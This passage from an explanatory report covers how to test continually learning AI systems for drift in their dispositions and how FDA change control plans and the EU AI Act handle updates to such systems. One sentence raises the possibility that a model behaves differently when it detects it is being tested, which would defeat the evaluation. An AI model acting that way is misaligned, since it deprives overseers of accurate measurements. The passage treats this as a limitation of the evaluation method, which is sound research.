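The operator should rerun the reference version each time instead of relying on its old score, because Kaplan found that scores for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The operator also needs a separate score for each disposition. In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, some individual scores changed even though the overall score didn't.

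Kaplan caused the drift by fine-tuning on fixed examples, so his results show that the test can detect a shift, but not that reinforcement learning from users would cause one. The questions also look like test questions, so the method could fail if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected his results, but he couldn't rule it out.

### Approving changes in advance

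Regulators have to decide whether each new version of a product needs a new approval. Feng and colleagues report that the FDA traditionally approved only locked algorithms in medical software and reviewed later updates separately, which prevented a product from improving as it gathered data. In 2019 the agency proposed that a company would list the changes it expected to make and describe a procedure for ensuring that each was acceptable. Once the FDA had approved both documents, the company could make those changes without asking again. Feng and colleagues point out that the proposal did not include specific designs for the procedure, and that companies would have a reason to list as many changes as they could.

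In December 2022, the US Congress put this approach into law by authorising the FDA to approve "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices. The agency published final guidance on such plans for software that uses AI in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission.

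The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical and hiring systems but would normally exclude a support assistant. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the law's requirements. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Article 15 also requires providers to design these learning systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

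The duty on feedback loops addresses one way a policy changes what it learns from, but its wording concerns biased outputs. It might not cover a news service that gradually shifts everyone's tastes, even if that service were a high-risk system.

Both sets of rules are easiest to apply when engineers know what they will change, such as when they plan to retrain a scan reader on images from a new type of scanner. Nobody can list in advance the policies that a continual learner will produce, but its developer can specify the learning rule, the limits on each update and the release gate. The regulator would then in effect be approving the process that produces and selects policies, and the details of the gate would matter more than the list of changes. A plan that compared each version only with the previous one could permit the decline that Feng and colleagues found in their simulations, even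 if every update followed the approved procedure.
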